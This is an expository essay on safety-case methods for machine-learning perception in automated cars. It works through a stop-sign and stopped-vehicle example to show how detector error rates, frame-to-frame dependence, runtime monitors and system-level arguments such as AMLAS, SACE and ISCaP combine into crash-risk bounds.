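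The figures are invented to illustrate the method, but they show how hard it is to judge a safeguard from a few runs. Denney and Pai suggest accepting at most two failures in ten runs. A safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would fail three or more times in ten runs 47% of the time, and four or more times 22% of the time. An operator who acted on every such result would often be investigating chance variation.

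The two updates are also inconsistent. If the safeguard had ten chances to act and succeeded in six, something must have triggered it ten times, but the calculation includes only four cases of obscured markings. If it had only four chances, it failed every time, and its estimated reliability should fall to 24/36, or 67%. A team using the method would have to record how often each safeguard was needed as well as how often it failed.

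Even so, the idea of drift applies to the stop-sign car. With twice as many false alarms as true ones, drivers will complain, and the manufacturer may lower the light threshold. If nothing happens for a month, it may lower the threshold again. A useful indicator would be the distance at which the car first detects each stop sign. If that distance shrinks from month to month, so does the safety margin, even if the car has stopped at every junction.

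### Assurance for the monitor itself

Several of these monitors themselves use machine learning. The taxiing monitor uses 280 decision trees trained on simulated images, and Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor contains neural networks. If a neural network needs a monitor because nobody can fully verify it, a monitor that contains neural networks seems to need one too.

The researchers accept much of this objection. Asaadi and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their monitor's software is reliable. Hodge and colleagues note that many learned methods lack the theoretical guarantees that safety certification needs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists ways monitors fail, such as old data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. It recommends that essential protection keep working on the machine when remote monitoring is unavailable.

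One reply is to use simpler monitors where possible. Engineers can test a light sensor and a threshold completely, and they can inspect rules in a way that they can't inspect millions of learned weights. Dario and colleagues say that rule-based monitors could potentially be verified and certified. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes this approach for another taxiing aircraft. It uses the controller and the aircraft's dynamics to derive conditions on the neural network's outputs, which a monitor can check during operation.

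The other reply is that the less a safety case relies on a monitor, the less evidence the monitor needs. If the safety case would hold without the monitor, and a false alarm only makes the car slow down gently, a weak monitor does little harm. If the safety case relies on the monitor to detect 95% of failures, the team has to demonstrate that detection rate. As with the stop signs, demonstrating it with 95% confidence requires testing the monitor on 59 separate, randomly chosen failures without a miss.

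I find no way to avoid that cost for a learned monitor, and its errors must also be different from the detector's.

### Outvoting expected errors

Expected errors need a different remedy, because they occur when every assumption holds and a monitor may have nothing unusual to detect. The rest of the car can tolerate them by combining several frames.

The car can keep an object in memory through a gap of a few frames. It can also use the majority result from a series of frames, as in an example from Hawkins and colleagues where the detector is right in 80% of frames.

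The guidance gives no figure for the improvement. With five frames, the majority is right if at least three are right. If the errors are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

If the five frames' errors are independent, the majority vote raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. But if a branch hides the sign, all five frames fail together. If errors always occur together, the vote is right only as often as a single frame, so accuracy stays at 80%. If any errors would occur together in half of all cases and are independent in the other half, accuracy is about 87%.

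Consecutive frames probably fail together more often than the first calculation implies, because the images are almost the same. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour moves only 60 centimetres between frames.

Voting also suppresses phantom stop signs. SR2 allows almost 18 of them a minute, but if these errors were independent and the car voted on separate blocks of five frames, a phantom would pass the vote about once every 4.7 hours. A round red advertisement could still pass every vote, because it looks like a stop sign in every frame.

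More frames help only if their errors are independent and the car has time. If each frame is 80% accurate and the errors are independent, the majority of 15 frames would be right 99.6% of the time. However, the car would need eight detections for a majority, which would take about ten frames, or a third of a second. In the earlier scenario with the parked van, the car had 0.28 seconds before it had to brake.

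The independence of the frames is therefore also an operational assumption, and it belongs in the log with the assumptions about daylight and the software version. A team can avoid relying on it by testing the vote directly, replaying recorded approaches to stop signs and counting how often the majority is correct early enough for the car to stop.

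## A calculated link from perception errors to crashes

Whether a detector's misses are independent matters even more when a safety case quantifies the risk of a crash. Salay and colleagues do this with the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), the template from Waterloo and DENSO. ISCaP uses the measured error rates of a perception component to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the component's errors cause a crash.

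### Errors that can cause a crash

ISCaP treats a perception task as a function *T* that gives the right answer for every input, and the component as a function *C* that approximates *T*. A *misperception* is a frame *x* for which *C*(*x*) differs from *T*(*x*). Most misperceptions are harmless, such as failing to detect a parked car in a side street when the vehicle is not about to hit it.

A crash usually requires several perception errors at a dangerous moment. A *hazardous misperception pattern* therefore combines a driving scenario in which the wrong action would cause a crash with the sequences of misperceptions that would lead to that action. In one of Salay and colleagues' examples, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. In the hazardous sequences, the detector misses an oncoming car, or misjudges its position or speed, for long enough that the waiting car turns in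 front of it.

A *perception-only condition* makes perception errors more likely without changing what the car has to do. Examples are poor light and an unusually shaped vehicle. Rain both blurs the sensor's view and makes the road slippery. Engineers would put the slippery road in the scenario and the poor visibility in the perception-only condition, but they could not treat the two as unrelated.

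In the stop-sign example, the scenario would be an approach to a junction with a stop sign, the error sequences would be those that leave the car too little room to brake, and fog would be a perception-only condition.

### How the bound is built

For a given pattern, the scenario has to occur, the component has to produce one of the error sequences, and the errors have to end in a crash. The chain rule of probability turns this into a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

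P(crash, errors, scenario) = P(crash | errors, scenario) × P(errors | scenario) × P(scenario)

These factors are the crash rate, the misperception rate and the exposure. If *cᵢ*, *mᵢ* and *eᵢ* are upper bounds on them for pattern *i*, then

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ *r* + Σᵢ *cᵢ* *mᵢ* *eᵢ*

where *r*, the residual, is a bound on crashes that none of the listed patterns covers. The engineers must also show that no misperception can cause a crash in the scenario unless it belongs to one of the listed sequences. If they decide that a crash takes 14 missed frames when 12 are enough, the formula leaves out some crashes and the bound is too low.

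The misperception rate depends heavily on conditions, so ISCaP splits it again:

P(errors | scenario) = Σⱼ P(errors | scenario, conditionⱼ) × P(conditionⱼ | scenario)

A team can take some of these numbers from public sources, such as weather records for fog and sales statistics for car colours. When the developers retrain the detector, its measured error rates change, but the scenarios, the exposure and the structure of the argument stay the same.

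A manufacturer can also use the formula in reverse, starting with an acceptable crash probability, dividing it among the patterns, and working out the error rate that the detector must achieve. This could supply the calculation that Stage 2 of AMLAS lacks.

The residual is the weakest part. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and basing *r* on the remaining 0.6%. But *r* has to be a probability per frame, and 0.6% is a share of crashes. The list also describes crashes by human drivers, as they acknowledge. People rarely mistake a round red advertisement for a stop sign, so human crash records are a poor guide to how often a detector's more unusual errors would hurt someone.

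### Metrics that count only hazardous errors

Component tests measure errors in single frames, while the formula needs the probability of a whole sequence. ISCaP connects them with a *linking expression*, which calculates the probability of the sequence from single-frame error rates. Salay and colleagues call these rates *risk-aware performance metrics*. For *N* test frames from the relevant scenario and condition, the metric is

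(1/*N*) Σ **1**[*C*(*x*) ∈ *H*(*y*)]

Here *y* is the right answer for frame *x*, and *H*(*y*) is the set of outputs that would be hazardously wrong when *y* is right. The bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. (The published definition has "∉" in place of "∈", which would count the harmless outputs. The case study counts the hazardous ones.)

Average precision, the measure behind York's MLR1, treats all objects of a class alike. A detector could therefore have good average precision and still cause fatal crashes, if it finds the cars parked along the kerb but misses the car directly ahead. One that always finds the car ahead but misses half the parked cars would have poor average precision, even though it would score perfectly on a metric for rear-end collisions.

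The same error rate can also affect safety more in one place than in another. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares perception failures of equal probability in different driving states. Failures on the open road reduced safety more than failures at intersections at high speed, but less at low speed. A single error rate for the whole operating area would hide this difference, whereas ISCaP calculates a separate rate for each scenario.

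### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car that approaches a stopped vehicle from behind. The car drives in a small city, by day and in clear weather, at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. A laser scanner (LiDAR) produces 10 frames per second, and a neural network called PointPillars finds the objects in them. A tracker keeps each object in memory until the network has missed it nine times in a row.

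The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and stops four metres short of a stopped vehicle ahead. In an emergency it can brake at 2.86 m/s². The hazard is that the tracker loses track of the stopped vehicle during braking, so the car stops braking and speeds up as if the road were clear.

The worst place for an interruption to begin is 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, where the car is travelling at about 7.9 metres per second. If the car accelerates at its maximum rate for 0.48 seconds, it reaches about 9.4 metres per second with about 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 metres. If it accelerates for any longer, it hits the vehicle. At 10 frames per second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The tracker compensates for the first nine missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14.

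An approach from top speed lasts at most 55 frames. If the network misses the vehicle in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the probability of at least 14 misses is

Σ (55 choose *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 14 to 55

Salay and colleagues estimated *p* using frames from KITTI, a public set of driving data from Karlsruhe, that showed a car directly ahead. They expected more misses in crowded scenes, which they defined as having over ten objects within 40 metres, so they measured those scenes separately. They then added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

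| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the network missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on *p* | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Bound on the probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

Weighting the two kinds of scene gives the misperception rate:

0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ ≈ 9.98 × 10⁻⁵

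That is about one approach in 10,000. For the crash rate, Salay and colleagues use 1, as if every approach with 14 misses ended in a crash. This is pessimistic, because two separate runs of nine misses would do no harm. For the exposure, they assume a stopped vehicle at every junction and a junction every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the share of frames that end an approach is 1.11/500, or 0.0022. The bound is therefore

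1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 ≈ 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame

plus the residual, which they leave unspecified because they analyse only one pattern.

### What the number is worth

The bound of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ is a probability per frame, and a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. Salay and colleagues do not convert it to an hourly rate, but at 36,000 frames an hour it allows about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. At 40 kilometres per hour, that is a crash about every 5,000 kilometres from this cause alone. The true rate could be far lower, because the figure is an upper bound based on several pessimistic assumptions, but a bound this high could not justify approving a car. The case study demonstrates the method and doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable.

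Salay and colleagues point out that crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the misperception rate. The network missed a smaller share of cars in crowded scenes than in normal ones, so this figure does not show that it needs more training on crowds. The bound for crowded scenes is higher only because it rests on 67 frames, of which the network missed three. With as many crowded frames as normal ones and the same miss rate, the overall bound would fall about ninefold without any change to the detector.

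The sampling margin also assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and three misses are too few for that approximation. The standard exact method puts the upper bound for three misses in 67 at about 0.154 instead of 0.110. That raises the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene from 0.2% to 3.6% and increases the final result about 16-fold.

The formula raises *p* to the power of at least 14, so a small error in *p* or a small improvement in the detector greatly changes the calculated risk. For example, lowering the bound on *p* in normal scenes from 6.7% to 5% would cut the probability of 14 misses about 30-fold. This sensitivity comes entirely from the assumption that the misses are independent.

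### When the misses come together

Salay and colleagues say that the assumption suits typical cars but fails for unusual ones, because a network that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They add that position errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, while those caused by a car's reflective paint recur in every frame. They propose using different linking expressions for typical and unusual cars, but leave this to future work.

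This table shows the calculated effect on the stopped-car result. Salay and colleagues give only the first row. The other rows use the same bounds on *p*, exposure and crash rate, and change only how the misses are related.

| How the misses are related | Misperception rate | Crash bound per frame | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 |
| Independent, plus one car in 1,000 that the network never detects | 0.0011 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 |
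| All or nothing: the network misses a car in every frame or in none | 0.07 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 |
| Misses always in groups of exactly 14 | 0.27 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 22 |

If the misses are fully dependent, as in the third row, the bound rises about 700-fold. The worst case is higher still, because 14 misses are enough for a crash, and the other 41 in an approach with 55 misses add nothing to the risk. For a given average miss rate, crashes are most frequent when every approach that has any misses has exactly 14.

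The second row is more worrying than the last two because a real detector could plausibly behave that way. A single car in 10,000 that the network never detects, perhaps a flatbed trailer or a car under a tarpaulin, would double the published bound. A test on 1,546 frames would almost certainly not include such a car. To show with 95% confidence that such cars are rarer than one in 10,000, a team would have to test the network on about 30,000 different cars and find that it detects them all.

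York's stop-sign example has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose a car needs four detections in about 40 frames, and its detector just meets SR1 on pooled frames. The car would fail to brake less than once in 10⁴⁰ approaches if the misses are independent, but once in 20 if the detector misses either every frame of an approach or none.

### A bound that does not need independence

One response is to assume the worst from the start. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) analyses a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. The car brakes as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold. The perception system produces *k* estimates between that threshold and the last point at which braking can still prevent a collision, and the car hits the object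 only if all of them wrongly exceed the threshold.

The probability that all *k* estimates fail cannot exceed the probability that any particular one fails, however the errors are related. So

expected collisions ≤ (smallest failure probability among the *k* frames) × (expected number of objects)

In the worked example, the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. If the road has fewer than one object per 100 kilometres, and the perception system fails in the last useful frame less than once in 1,000 times, the upper bound on the collision rate is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, which meets the target.

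Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independence only to show that a car is unsafe. If the car would miss its safety target even with independent errors, and real errors tend to occur together, then the real car misses it too. This is a sensible use of a doubtful assumption, but it can leave a wide range of targets undecided. Suppose the car has four chances to detect an object and fails at each with probability 0.1. The probability of failing at all four is one in 10,000 if the failures are independent and one in 10 if they always coincide. If the target lies between those values, this method can't determine whether the car meets it.

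This approach needs much less data than road testing alone. A target of one collision per million kilometres can be split into a failure probability below 0.001 and a rate of fewer than one object per 1,000 kilometres. If the true values are half those limits, a team needs 15,922 test frames and about 26,500 kilometres of road data for a good chance of proving both at 90% confidence overall. Showing the same thing by driving alone would take about 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. The reduction depends on the frames showing different objects.

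To keep the bound simple, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that unnecessary braking is harmless, though they acknowledge that this is not true on a real road. A car that brakes after a single detection would brake for almost every phantom stop sign that SR2 permits. If the designers make it wait for four detections, detecting a real sign in one frame is no longer enough to make it brake, and the bound no longer holds. Salay and colleagues add that the analysis does not cover conditions that impair perception, such as poor weather.

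### Fault trees for learned components

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a more traditional method to get from hazards to error rates. Its main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables.

The analysis begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers take each flow of data in the system and ask what would happen if it arrived too late, had the wrong value or had no value. A wrong value from the object detector, for example, could make the vehicle steer erratically and come too close to a pipeline. The engineers combine these chains of events in a *fault tree*, a diagram that shows which combinations of small failures produce a large one. Given probabilities for the small failures at the bottom of the tree, they can calculate the probability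 of the large one at the top. They can also start with a tolerable probability at the top and divide it among the components.

A fault tree can represent backups, which the stopped-car example lacks. For the stop-sign car, camera failure and map failure would be inputs to an AND gate, which requires both to occur. Multiplying their rates would again assume that the failures are independent.

For the learned component, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability of misclassifying a random input. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

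λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability of an error there. Because Opᵢ describes actual use, λ avoids MLR1's dependence on the mix of test images. To estimate λᵢ, Dong and colleagues make many small changes to an image and count how often the answer becomes wrong, so the figure also reflects how fragile the network is.

On a synthetic problem with inputs on a square, the network's ordinary test error was 1.8% and the estimate of λ was about 0.5%. Images have far too many cells to evaluate them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images and sample a few cells. They list several assumptions that remain hard to justify, including that the available data represent real use.

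Two gaps matter for the stop-sign car. The definition of λ assumes that successive inputs are independent, but successive frames from one approach are not. Dong and colleagues also develop the safety argument only for classification, leaving localisation, detection timing and tracking to future work, and the stopped-car calculation depends on detection timing and tracking. The fault tree does not produce a numerical requirement for the underwater vehicle either. Dong and colleagues propose using the performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but say that data on it are lacking.

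### Testing sequences instead of frames

Later work confirms that persistent errors should be treated separately. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a framework that inserts perception errors into a driving system and records the accidents. Permanent errors raised the odds of an accident by a factor of 3.86, more than intermittent errors did.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, apply ISCaP to the stopped-car scenario with a camera-based detector, and avoid the independence assumption by leaving out the step from single frames to sequences. After excluding conditions in which the detector was unreliable, such as certain dark city streets, they put the rate of hazardous misses at 0.23 per frame and use this directly as the misperception rate. With an exposure of 0.0022, the bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame,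 or about 18 crashes an hour. This figure is a poor measure of the car's safety, but it shows that a typical detector cannot pass if the argument treats every missed frame as a missed approach.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima, two of ISCaP's designers, propose a better solution in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which is to measure sequences of missed frames directly. They start from an interruption in braking and work backwards through the planner and the tracker to the sequences that could cause it. They would then use recorded drives to estimate how often the detector produces such a sequence in each set of conditions. A trailer missed in all 55 frames counts as one failed approach, so the team needs no assumption about how the misses are related.

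This requires more data, because each approach now provides one observation instead of 55. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 recorded approaches without a failure, the same number as for the undetectable cars above and for the same reason. However, a team can replay the recordings for every new version of the detector.

The length of a sequence also indicates how severe a crash could be. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travelling at 54 kilometres per hour can lose up to 1.97 seconds of braking without colliding, while a crash in the most severe injury class requires a loss of more than 3.57 seconds. A manufacturer can therefore set a stricter limit on longer sequences.

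They checked the backward reasoning by deleting detections from a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. Their model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. In 100 simulated runs for each number of misses, the car never crashed with 23, crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and crashed every time with 27. The model's prediction was conservative, mainly because it assumed harder acceleration than the car produced. Czarnecki and Kuwajima then suggest limiting the probability of 24 or more misses, which removes that safety margin. With no crashes in 100 runs, the true crash rate at 23 misses could still be as high as about 3%.

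Their limit of 16 frames applies only if the tracker has already detected the stopped vehicle. Otherwise the tracker has nothing to keep in memory, and the limit is seven. Salay and colleagues' figure of 14 depends on the same condition, although they do not state it. If the network has not detected the vehicle before braking should begin, their car continues at 40 kilometres per hour and is too close to stop after about 12 missed frames. This hardly changes the result if misses are independent, because 12 in a row are so unlikely, but it could matter if the vehicle is hard to see from a distance.

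All these calculations count missed objects and leave out phantom ones. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers both. It scores a phantom by how much speed the car loses needlessly, and a missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it. In one example, the tracker followed a phantom about 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. These scores measure how bad an error is once it has happened, so to use them in a crash bound, a team would still have to find out how often errors of a given severity occur.

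## The component's argument inside the system's safety case

A crash bound such as ISCaP's still needs a place in the safety case for the whole car, and so does the AMLAS case for the detector. The AMLAS case depends on four things that the detector's developers cannot establish alone:

- the allocated requirement is right (assumption A1.1);
- the rest of the car tolerates the detector's errors;
- the car copes when an operational assumption fails;
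- the whole car behaves safely in realistic scenarios, which Stage 6 has left to others since 2025.

The engineers responsible for the car have to supply the missing support. York's guidance for them is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments).

### From the operating context to a hazardous scenario

SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, has eight stages that run alongside an ordinary system safety process. As in AMLAS, the team completes an argument pattern at the end of each stage. The right-hand column applies the stages to the stop-sign car.

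| Stage | Work | Stop-sign car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, where it does it and in which scenarios | Approaching junctions by day, including ones with a parked van |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyse the system's decisions | The car enters a junction without stopping |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Write system-level safety requirements and any reduced limits | The car must stop at every stop sign on its path |
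| 4. Safety requirements | Pass the requirements down through each level of the design | The detector receives SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| 5. Design | Justify redundancy, fault tolerance and monitors | The car remembers a sign between frames |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Find out how the chosen design can fail, and add safeguards | The detector never finds a half-hidden sign |
| 7. Operation out of context | Recognise the limits of the operating context and stay safe beyond them | The car notices dusk and hands over |
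| 8. Verification | Test each level of the design, or prove properties of it | Detector tests, then scenarios with the whole car |

Stage 1 produces an Operational Domain Model, SACE's general term for what carmakers call the ODD. Its level of detail matters. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose model lists "walls" but not their material, although a laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent wall. For the stop-sign car, the entry "stop signs" doesn't specify whether a school crossing patrol's handheld sign is included. SR1, which covers "any stop sign", is therefore ambiguous too.

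To find hazardous scenarios, the team breaks each operating scenario into steps and looks for the points at which the system makes a decision. It then compares the real surroundings with what the system believes about them, and lists the options. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a robot with an object in its path. The same analysis for a stop sign looks like this:

| Stop sign on the car's path? | Does the car register one? | Decision | Outcome |
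|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Drive on | Hazardous: the car enters the junction without stopping |
| Yes | No | Drive on | Hazardous: the car enters the junction without stopping |
| No | Yes | Stop | Possibly hazardous: a vehicle behind may hit the car |
| No | No | Drive on | Safe |

The missed sign leads to SR1 and the phantom sign to SR2. SR3, which concerns position, is easier to overlook because Hawkins and colleagues recommend yes-or-no questions about the surroundings. If the question is "Is there a stop sign ahead?", the answer is yes even when the sign applies only to traffic leaving the motorway. The team has to ask whether the sign applies to the car's own path.

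A hazardous scenario in SACE consists of the operating scenario, the real state of the surroundings and the decision. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave out the system's belief, which they treat as a possible cause of the hazardous scenario. A missed detection is therefore only one way for the car to enter the junction at speed. The object database could also discard the sign, or the decision component could fail to act on it. Since AMLAS covers only the detector, someone working on the whole car has to divide the tolerable risk among all three components.

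In Stage 3 the team can also define a *reduced operating domain*, a stricter set of limits for when part of the system is impaired. Suppose light fog cuts the detector's reliable range from 80 metres to 40. The car needs 55 metres to brake from 40 miles per hour, but only about 31 metres from 30 miles per hour. Limiting the car to 30 miles per hour in light fog would restore a margin of about 9 metres without changing the detector.

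### Where an AMLAS case plugs in

The connection is in Stage 4. A requirement passes down through levels of the design, which SACE calls tiers, until it reaches a part that engineers can build. For the stop-sign car, the tiers might be:

1. **The car** stops at every stop sign on its path, with at most one miss in 20,000.
2. **The control block** commands braking at least 55 metres before the line.
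3. **Perception** reports each sign early enough for that command.
4. **The object detector** meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

For every requirement, the team claims (G4.3) that one or more requirements at the next tier adequately capture its intent. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to explain why the lower requirements are sufficient, and warn that recording which requirement came from which is not enough. When a requirement reaches a component that uses machine learning, the team may assure that component with AMLAS (Stage 4, Note 17).

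Evidence about the component can then support the system's safety case. Note 31, in Stage 8 of SACE, refers to AMLAS again for verifying such components. AMLAS's top claim, that the component satisfies its allocated requirements, can support SACE's claim G8, that evidence at this tier shows a requirement is satisfied. The SACE patterns have no box for an AMLAS case, so the team has to add this link itself.

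Claim G4.3 provides the support that assumption A1.1 lacks. In the example, somebody would have to explain how detecting signs in 95% of frames ensures that the car misses no more than one sign in 20,000. A calculation like ISCaP's could provide that explanation, but SACE does not prescribe a method.

There is also a risk that nobody will justify the last of the three steps, from perception to SR1, which is probably the hardest. The introduction to SACE excludes developing requirements for individual components and refers readers to other guidance, giving AMLAS as the example, but AMLAS assumes that those requirements are already correct. SACE's Stage 4 seems to contradict the introduction, since it describes requirements for components and its example architecture goes down to the detection function. It is safer to read Stage 4 as applying all the way to the detector, because a team that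 followed the introduction literally could leave the last step unsupported.

Stages 5 and 6 of SACE cover the detector's errors. A team that relies on a map or a second sensor can justify this in Stage 5, whereas AMLAS has no separate claim for it. Hawkins and colleagues add that redundant parts need to differ, because identical ones fail on the same inputs. The Stage 6 analysis must consider each component's known limitations and the conditions in which it performs worse. For a detector, this information comes from the people who trained it, so a team that combines SACE with the 2025 paper still needs the erroneous behaviour log from 2021.

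Broken assumptions are mostly addressed in Stage 7, where Hawkins and colleagues are cautious about handing control to a person. They cite a finding that drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 40 miles per hour, the car travels more than 600 metres in that time, over twice the distance in the earlier example of a handover at dusk.

Whole-car tests belong in Stage 8, the part that the July 2026 edition mainly revises. One paragraph of the revision mistakenly assigns testing to claim G8.2, but the diagrams label testing G8.1 and formal verification G8.2. A larger gap remains after deployment, because SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". The operator's safety management has to support that part of the claim.

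### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate how difficult this is to define by citing a UK Law Commission public consultation, which offered three benchmarks for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and something better than the average driver. None won a majority. York's stop-sign example uses the competent and careful driver, so the permitted number of missed signs depends on a benchmark that the public has not clearly endorsed.

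SACE notes that the people who accept a risk are often not the people exposed to it. For example, engineers judge whether a car is safe enough, while its passengers and other road users bear the consequences. SACE therefore requires the team to document which risks each group will accept, at least for operation outside the intended context.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place an ethics argument above this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument has four parts:

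- an ethics argument, based on a York method called PRAISE, which explains how safety was weighed against values such as fairness and human autonomy;
- a system safety argument, based on SACE;
- an argument for models built for one purpose, based on AMLAS;
- an argument for general-purpose models, which draws on capability evaluations, independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave.

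The ethics argument matters even for a stop-sign detector. If the developers lower the confidence score at which the car accepts a detection, it will miss fewer signs but brake more often for signs that aren't there. Drivers on the crossing road become safer, but those behind the car are more likely to run into it. An engineer can estimate both effects, but the estimates don't determine how much of one risk is worth accepting to reduce the other. Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to be able to understand and accept such trade-offs.

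The argument for general-purpose models would matter if the manufacturer adapted a large vision model that another company had trained without any particular car in mind. The manufacturer would then need evidence about both that model and its use in the car.

BIG adds less to the step from detector to car, where it builds on the existing SACE and AMLAS patterns. John McDermid, the director of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, describes it as integrating and consolidating such methods, which seems fair. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and adding another argument on top does not answer them.

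### A guard beside the detector

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) are more pessimistic about the component. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a report Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, they assume that a learned sensor will often not be good enough by itself. The safety case therefore covers the sensor together with guards that detect when it is performing poorly and recovery actions that bring the system back to safety.

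The guards check the environment and the sensor's internal health and behaviour. In their main example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards because the guards need stronger assurance than the sensor. Recovery also uses conventional software. For the stop-sign car, a guard could compare the car's position with a map of junctions and slow the car if the detector has found no sign where the map shows one.

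It is hard to keep to this rule. One of their examples of an environmental guard is a confidence value that the neural network learns to produce. During training, the network gives a prediction *P* and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the training software scores the adjusted prediction

*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*

where *T* is the right answer. If the network gives a stop sign a score of 0.6 and its confidence is 0.25, the adjusted prediction is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9, which is much closer to the truth. The network pays a penalty for low confidence, so it learns to ask for this help only when it is likely to be wrong. But the confidence comes from the same network as the detection. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it would probably not be diverse enough to serve as the only monitor.

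The most important part of the template is a *side claim* that the sensor, guards and recovery actions together give the system the property it needs. This claim justifies the step from the parts to the whole. A team could show that all three work separately and still fail to establish the side claim, for instance because a guard raises the alarm too late to brake.

A safety case often replaces the claim "the component is safe" with "the component meets these requirements". Bloomfield and colleagues require a side claim to justify this replacement, stating that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. AMLAS records much the same proposition, but as an assumption (A1.1). The difference matters because an assessor can see that a claim without evidence is unfinished but may take an assumption as settled.

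The templates also provide for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim could fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a known type of stop sign that the detector always misses. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as verification images that all came from one city. The team searches for defeaters and records them in the argument. It then answers each one, narrows the claim or changes the design. One defeater on the published list is that the sensor and its guard perform poorly in the same situations. Another is that a guard that intervenes too readily makes the wider system unsafe, as when a car brakes hard for no reason.

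A diagram that includes objections guards against wishful thinking better than one that contains only supporting claims, but it still depends on people thinking of the right objections. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to find them, and leave a systematic process for identifying defeaters to further research. They also leave to further research how to calculate the confidence that remains once a team has answered the objections, so the final judgement is usually qualitative.

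Their examples also show that the evidence available at the time fell far short of supporting a convincing safety claim about a car. A record of 110 disengagements (occasions when a car left automated mode) in 1.4 million miles might support a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Conventional vehicles in the United States had about two crashes per million miles. A disengagement is not a crash, and they call their example claims speculative, but restructuring the argument would not close a gap that large.

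### Contracts between the component and the car

An *assume-guarantee contract* makes the division of responsibility explicit. Simon Burton, a specialist in the safety of automated driving, and his colleagues have applied the idea to machine learning in cars. In its simplest form, a contract for a model *M* states that, for every input *x*,

*A*(*x*) ⇒ *G*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

If the input satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output satisfies the guarantee *G*. The supplier of the stop-sign detector might assume daylight, a clean camera and 30 frames per second, and guarantee that the detector finds any sign within 80 metres. No supplier could honestly promise this for every image, so a realistic guarantee would be a rate, such as finding the sign in 95% of frames.

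If an assumption is false, the contract promises nothing. The detector can miss every sign at night without breaking it. The supplier is responsible for the guarantee, and the manufacturer that builds the detector into the car is responsible for keeping the assumptions true or noticing when they fail. In probabilities,

P(miss) ≤ P(miss | *A*) + P(not *A*)

Suppose the car misses one sign in 20,000 when the assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail for 1% of signs. The upper bound on missed signs is then about one in 100, almost all of it from failed assumptions. If a monitor catches 95% of those failures and the car always responds safely, the bound falls to about one in 1,800. A better detector would hardly change either figure.

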